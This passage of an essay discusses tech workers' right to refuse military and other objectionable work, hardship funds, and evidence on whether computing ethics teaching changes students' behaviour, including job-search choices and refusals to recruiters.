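Hardship funds help people after they have left. If 1,000 employees each paid in $50 a month, the fund would raise $600,000 a year, enough to cover six months of living costs for twelve people at $8,000 a month each. Supporting the six engineers who have to leave under the pledge would cost $288,000, far less than the $2.5 million the company might spend on bonuses. A fund can also make people willing to leave with less assurance that others will join them, because they lose less if the others stay. It could also pay for an H-1B worker's immigration lawyer, but few funds could replace the shares that a senior researcher gives up.

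### The case against a right to refuse

Employers have real reasons to resist a formal right to refuse. A company promises its customers to finish the work, and it can't plan if staff may drop out at any time. Colleagues who don't object, or don't dare to, have to take on more work. Managers would have to judge whether each objection is sincere or accept them all, even from people who just find a project dull. They also couldn't limit the right to popular causes. An engineer who thinks abortion is wrong could refuse to maintain a clinic's booking system, and one who blames Google for abandoning the army could refuse to work for any other customer.

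How serious these problems are depends mostly on how many people can do the work. Suppose 30% of staff would refuse a military project, about the share of students with a concern in the *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* survey. If a company has 1,000 suitable engineers and needs 40, it can choose from 700 willing people. But if only four specialists understand a system and the project needs three of them, there is a 35% chance that fewer than three will agree. A small defence contractor may often be in that position, but Google is in it much less often.

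Employers could reduce the remaining problems by asking engineers to raise objections when the work is assigned, requiring a few weeks' handover, and excluding people who joined specifically to do military work from the right to refuse. German courts already weigh similar factors, and German industry has operated under them since 1989.

A right to refuse may also worry managers because, even if each engineer holds it separately, it can become a collective veto on work that only a few people can do. In the example of the ten engineers, the company could let five transfer and still keep the contract, but if a sixth asked, it would have to refuse her or lose the business. None of the six would need to know that the others would ask too, because none would be risking her job. Supporters may welcome this veto, but it raises the democratic objection again, and an employer could reasonably reserve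 the power to turn down the last few requests.

The right to refuse is hardest to apply to general-purpose AI. An engineer can decline to build a targeting tool, but a researcher who makes Gemini better at reading images improves it for both hospitals and armies, and moving to another role on the team wouldn't change that. She would have to refuse to work on Google's main product to keep her work away from the military, and no employer is likely to keep paying her if she did. For researchers like her, the union's demands for a restored pledge and an independent ethics body matter more than an individual right to refuse.

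## What can ethics teaching change?

A right to refuse helps only engineers who notice that their work may be harmful and are prepared to object. Many universities try to teach computing students both. Students usually leave ethics classes more interested in the subject and more confident about discussing it, but researchers have rarely checked whether these students behave differently at work.

### What computing students learn

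Universities mostly teach computing ethics either through a stand-alone course that lasts a term or through an embedded module, which takes up a session or two of a technical course. A databases course, for instance, might include a class on privacy. Either format may include a code of conduct such as ACM's.

Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’*, reviewed computer science degrees at 250 universities in 33 countries. A third of the degrees required a stand-alone course in computing ethics, and 46% of the universities didn't offer one. The review didn't count ethics modules embedded in other courses. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, counted both stand-alone courses and embedded modules in a random sample of 100 US programmes and found that 55% required some ethics.

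Higher-ranked universities seem less likely to require an ethics course. Weichert and colleagues found that, among US universities in the world's top 200 for computer science, those requiring one had an average rank of 120, compared with 65 for those offering none.

Casey Fiesler and colleagues studied the syllabuses of 115 technology ethics courses in 2020. Most covered law and policy, privacy and surveillance, philosophy, and inequality and human rights, but none covered military uses of technology, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, a 2026 survey of job-seeking students. That paper also examines syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents. Only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. A student could therefore learn a lot about biased algorithms without discussing whether to accept a job.

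Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, looked at seven academic years of ethics modules at Harvard and found none in the theory of computation, which studies what computers can and can't solve. Dougherty, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, suggests a short exercise for theory courses. Students already learn to solve one problem by translating it into another, and they could also write about what the translation leaves out. For example, a company that treats hiring as a classification problem keeps only what its measure of accuracy captures. The exercise would also suit a targeting classifier, because whether a building matches a pattern is a different question from whether an army may bomb it.

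### Noticing a problem

To refuse harmful work, an engineer has to notice the problem, reason about it, intend to act, and then act. A class could help with any of these steps without helping with the rest. Teachers also can't measure success by counting refusals. A student who takes a job in missile defence after careful thought, because she believes it protects people, has acted on her judgement as much as one who turns the job down.

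Most evaluations measure students' interest and confidence, which may make them more likely to notice ethical problems, but these measures don't show whether they do. Philosophers helped design Harvard's modules, and more than 80% of students in every pilot course found the sessions interesting, according to *Embedded EthiCS* (2018). *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports that Northeastern University's modules improved students' moral attitudes and left them feeling better prepared for ethical problems in their careers.

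The University of Toronto has one of the larger programmes, with more than 8,000 enrolments in a single year in computer science courses that include ethics modules. In early 2021, Diane Horton and colleagues tested two modules there in an introductory course for computer science majors. Somerset, in *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, summarises the study. Students discussed Covid contact tracing, each arguing for an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or of someone who cared most about privacy. The researchers compared 217 of these students with 624 in a similar course without the modules. Both groups answered six questions about their interest and confidence before and after, for a maximum score of 42:

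| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With modules | 28.1 | 32.4 | +4.3 |
| Without modules | 27.9 | 28.2 | +0.3 |

Students who took the ethics modules gained about two-thirds of a point more per question than students who didn't. But the researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, and the group without modules had a higher proportion of women. Students who have just spent two sessions on ethics may also guess which answers their teachers want.

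The gain doesn't seem to last without reminders. In 2023 Horton and colleagues reported that scores fell between terms and recovered when students took another module. They also reported that taking several modules in one term had no more effect than taking one. They concluded that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough.

A third Toronto study, from 2024, came closer to measuring whether students notice problems. It followed students into work placements, and its results suggest that modules can help them recognise and deal with ethical issues there, according to the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*. The researchers said the question needed further study.

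Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Among the 278 with industry experience, those who valued ethics training more were somewhat more likely to say they had noticed an ethical problem at work. Ethics training may have helped them notice the problem, but encountering one could also have convinced them that the training matters.

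### Reasoning about it and intending to act

Codes of conduct seem to do little for people's reasoning, at least when read briefly. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short ethical scenarios. They told some participants to consider ACM's code, and found no observable difference between their answers and those of a control group. An engineer who has already decided that a task is wrong may still find it helpful to quote a code to her manager.

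Ethical theories may not help much either. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes a study of students in a computing ethics course at a small American university. Few of them referred to the theories they had learned when they discussed hypothetical cases, and many knew what they thought without them. In some of the cases, a large majority chose the same answer, such as setting an app to its highest level of privacy by default.

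Engineering degrees may weaken students' motivation to act. The sociologist Erin Cech followed about 300 engineering students at four American colleges and published the results in 2014. She asked how much they cared about their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. On the whole, students cared less about these by the end of their studies. Those who thought their programme emphasised such matters cared more.

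Cech's results don't prove that students' courses caused the decline, because students change for many reasons in four years, including worry about finding work. Her surveys also predate the recent spread of embedded modules. But if she is right about engineering culture, a module or two has to counteract years of teaching in which technical skill matters most. People in Padiyath and colleagues' survey still rated technical training as more important than ethics training, by 5.2 to 4.6 on a six-point scale.

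Nearly all the students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* had received some ethics teaching, yet the students ranked ethical concerns last of six considerations in their job searches. Pay came first, followed by professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. The researchers then asked students about companies they had applied to despite a relevant moral concern. Only 55% said learning about the company's conduct made them less likely to apply.

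Some other students mentioned salary and prestige, and some thought every large company did similar things. Students also said that someone else would take the job anyway. Canadians were more likely to say they were desperate for work. A better grasp of moral theory would not relieve the financial pressure on one respondent, who would accept an internship "from Satan if it means I don't go homeless".

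A student's university may affect where they apply for jobs more than any ethics module does. In the survey, 83% of respondents at Toronto and Waterloo had applied to at least one of five large technology companies, compared with 40% at Queen's University. The sample was small, and the students may have differed before they enrolled. But the researchers point out that these companies recruit actively at Toronto and Waterloo, where students also compete more for prestigious jobs.

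### From the classroom to the canteen

The best evidence that an ethics class can change what people do comes from a study of students' lunches. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is well known for defending animal rights, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the assigned topic and took part in a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a related video.

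The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, compared with 29% of the charity group.

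These results are hard to dismiss as students telling teachers what they want to hear, because the receipts recorded what the students bought. The results are evidence against the view that ethics teaching never affects conduct. That view had seemed plausible because Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had earlier found that philosophers who specialise in ethics behaved no better than other professors.

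A slight change of mind can affect what a student eats for lunch, but it may not be enough to change her career decisions. A student who skips a burger can buy something else at the next counter for about the same price. An engineer who refuses work may face objections from a manager, and one who turns down a job may not get another offer for months. Students also choose lunch far more often than they choose jobs, which they do once every few years. A student who gives up meat on Tuesday can eat it again on Wednesday, and the brief change can still show up somewhere in 28 receipts.

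The class on meat also used a reading that argued for a conclusion. Horton and colleagues try to avoid that, as one of their principles is to teach students "how, not what to think". Teachers have good reason to be careful, especially about military work, because informed people disagree about it. But a neutral discussion may have less effect on behaviour than an article arguing that students should stop doing something.

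Researchers could run a similar trial on job searches. A fair measure would be the share of students who apply to companies whose work they have said they object to, because it doesn't assume that any particular employer is bad. Suppose half of the students with an objection apply anyway, and a class reduces this to 43%, a fall of seven percentage points as in the meat trial. Researchers would need about 800 such students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university as large as Toronto might recruit that many over several years.

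Surveys offer only weak evidence about whether ethics courses lead people to act. Padiyath and colleagues looked at 132 people who had noticed an ethical problem at work. Those who felt more capable of dealing with such problems, and had more faith that workplaces respond to them, were more likely to say they had acted. In the wider survey, people who had taken an ethics course scored higher on both beliefs, but the researchers didn't report whether they also acted more often.

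A course that gives students more faith in employers may leave them badly prepared. One statement in the survey was that workplaces are "responsive to addressing these concerns", but engineers who objected to whole products or contracts have often found their employers unresponsive. People who had taken a course were also slightly more inclined to believe that technology can solve any problem given enough resources.

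### Ben Green's criticism

Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that technology ethics wrongly concentrates on individual engineers, who seldom decide which contracts their company signs. University courses tend to teach engineers to make better decisions, as though harmful products came mainly from thoughtless design. Executives can keep engineers from learning what a project is for, and those who find out and protest often resign or lose their jobs while the project continues. Green thinks the most notable improvements have come from activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars acting together.

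He also thinks that this focus on individuals benefits the companies. If the public blames harm on engineers' choices, it pays less attention to business models and monopoly power, and a company can publish ethical principles without changing much. Google adopted principles after the Maven protest and was pursuing new Pentagon contracts a few years later.

According to Weichert and colleagues, Deborah Raji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing AI ethics syllabuses. Raji's group argues that teaching individual morality doesn't noticeably change how students do research or build products. It can also encourage an engineer to see herself as a "solitary saviour" who needs no help from lawyers, policy experts or the people her system affects.

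The meat trial is some evidence that teaching individuals can have an effect. But it also supports Green's point about power, because engineers don't have the control over what their company sells that diners have over what they eat.

One reply to Green is that people must see a problem before they organise. The cloud engineers who delayed Google's air gap in 2018 had to work out what it was for and decide they objected before they could refuse together. Laura Nolan understood what Project Maven could do to people under surveillance partly because she had read about life under drones in Pakistan. A class that helps engineers make such connections may lead some of them to start a petition or talk to a reporter later.

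Green could accept much of this. He says improving engineers' design decisions can be useful, and he counts technology workers among those whose collective action has worked. His criticism is a reason to change what ethics courses cover. Students studying Maven could discuss whether analysing drone footage is wrong, then who at Google could cancel the contract, what they stood to lose, and how employees who had never met found one another.

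### Teaching students what refusal costs

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* recommends giving students realistic dilemmas, including ones about job searches, before they face them. A course that took the cost of refusing seriously could go further and teach practical skills. For example:

| Subject | What students could do in class |
|---|---|
| Employment law | Write one letter about a customer's conduct and another about their own duties, then work out which of them US labour law is more likely to protect |
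| Contracts | Read a sample job offer, find the vesting dates and any non-disparagement clause, and list what to ask before signing |
| Savings | Calculate how long they could go without pay after one year and three years in a first job, with and without a work visa |
| Raising concerns | Propose a less harmful design to a classmate playing a manager, then decide what to do when the manager says no |
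| Finding allies | Answer an anonymous poll about their moral concerns and guess how their classmates answered |

The lesson on savings needs only simple arithmetic. A graduate who spends $3,000 a month and saves $1,000 a month has four months of living costs after a year. If she rents a more expensive flat and saves nothing, she may have to do whatever her manager asks. It is easier to choose between the flat and the savings before she signs the lease. A classmate on a visa would learn that extra savings do little for her, and that she should ask how easily she could move to another team.

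The poll may be the quickest exercise and the most useful. Students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* underestimated their peers' concern about privacy as well as about military work. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, only 1% thought that was the typical view in their field. Engineers who wrongly believe they are alone in their concern are less likely to look for allies, and a teacher could correct that belief in five minutes by showing the class its own answers.

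Teachers can give all of these lessons without telling students which work to refuse. An engineer who wants to leave a company because it won't help the army would need the same advice about contracts and savings as one who objects to weapons. Teachers would have to keep the legal material up to date and make clear that it can't replace advice about a particular case. They might also frighten some students into silence by listing everything an engineer can lose by refusing. A good course would therefore spend as much time on less risky steps, such as asking for a transfer, as on those losses.

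Universities could also reduce the financial cost of refusing work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* suggests helping students who want to work for non-profits or government, and points to schemes that forgive law graduates' loans in return for public service. A computing graduate with less debt could turn down a doubtful job more easily, whether or not she had taken an ethics course.

Engineers who have already graduated would need ethics teaching at work. Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, proposes an AI tool that takes technology workers through an imaginary geopolitical story, followed by a workshop of up to an hour with colleagues. Nobody has tested the design. The story avoids real countries and current events so that the discussion feels less threatening. That may make people more willing to talk, but they would still have to work out for themselves how the story applied to their employer's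 contracts.

### Refusing before anyone hires you

Students can first use what they learn when they look for work. They also have the least to lose then by refusing work they judge harmful, because an applicant has no salary, shares or work visa from that employer.

IEEE Spectrum's *Engineers Say “No Thanks” to Silicon Valley Recruiters, Citing Ethical Concerns* describes two of the engineers who told recruiters in 2018 that they objected to what the recruiters' companies were doing. Anna Geiduschek, a software engineer at Dropbox, told an Amazon recruiter that she would never consider working there while it hosted Palantir's software, which US immigration agents used to build deportation cases. Jackie Luo, an engineer at Square, turned down Google partly because of its plan for a censored search engine in China.

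Luo and Geiduschek were both polite, since a recruiter has no say over contracts. Luo reasoned that recruiters can tell managers when a company's conduct makes it harder to find candidates. The Amazon recruiter replied to Geiduschek, "Wow I honestly had no idea", and promised to tell the company's leaders. Geiduschek admitted that she might be a "one-off example", but thought Amazon might react differently if many people wrote such emails.

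Neither woman risked much, because both already had good jobs. They were also writing when companies competed fiercely for engineers. A graduate in a weak job market gives up more by refusing an offer, and the company can replace her more easily. She may still lose little by asking a recruiter who the product's users are before she decides whether to apply. Students have asked companies such as Facebook, Lockheed Martin and Chevron similar questions in interviews and at career fairs.

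In a public letter in 2018, engineering students at Stanford and other universities refused in advance to work on weapons. According to Scientific American, they also promised not to take any job at a technology company that hadn't ruled out letting armed forces use its products as weapons.

The letter can't show whether its signers kept that promise, and outsiders would find it hard to judge. Their promise to push "our companies" to renounce autonomous weapons suggests they expected to work for some companies that hadn't yet done so. A signer who joined Google in 2019 could say she had kept her word, because Google then ruled out building weapons. When Google dropped that rule in 2025, she would have had to leave or start pushing, and she might reasonably have thought signing a petition was enough. To find out what the signers did, someone would have to ask them where they had worked and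 what each employer's policy was at the time.

Other students with concerns about military work have set themselves looser conditions. One student in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* said that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would affect whether they accepted a job. That postpones the decision until an offer arrives, when salary and prestige are hardest to ignore. A student who wants to keep to a limit would do better to write it down before applying, show it to a friend, and review it whenever she changes jobs or her employer changes its policy.
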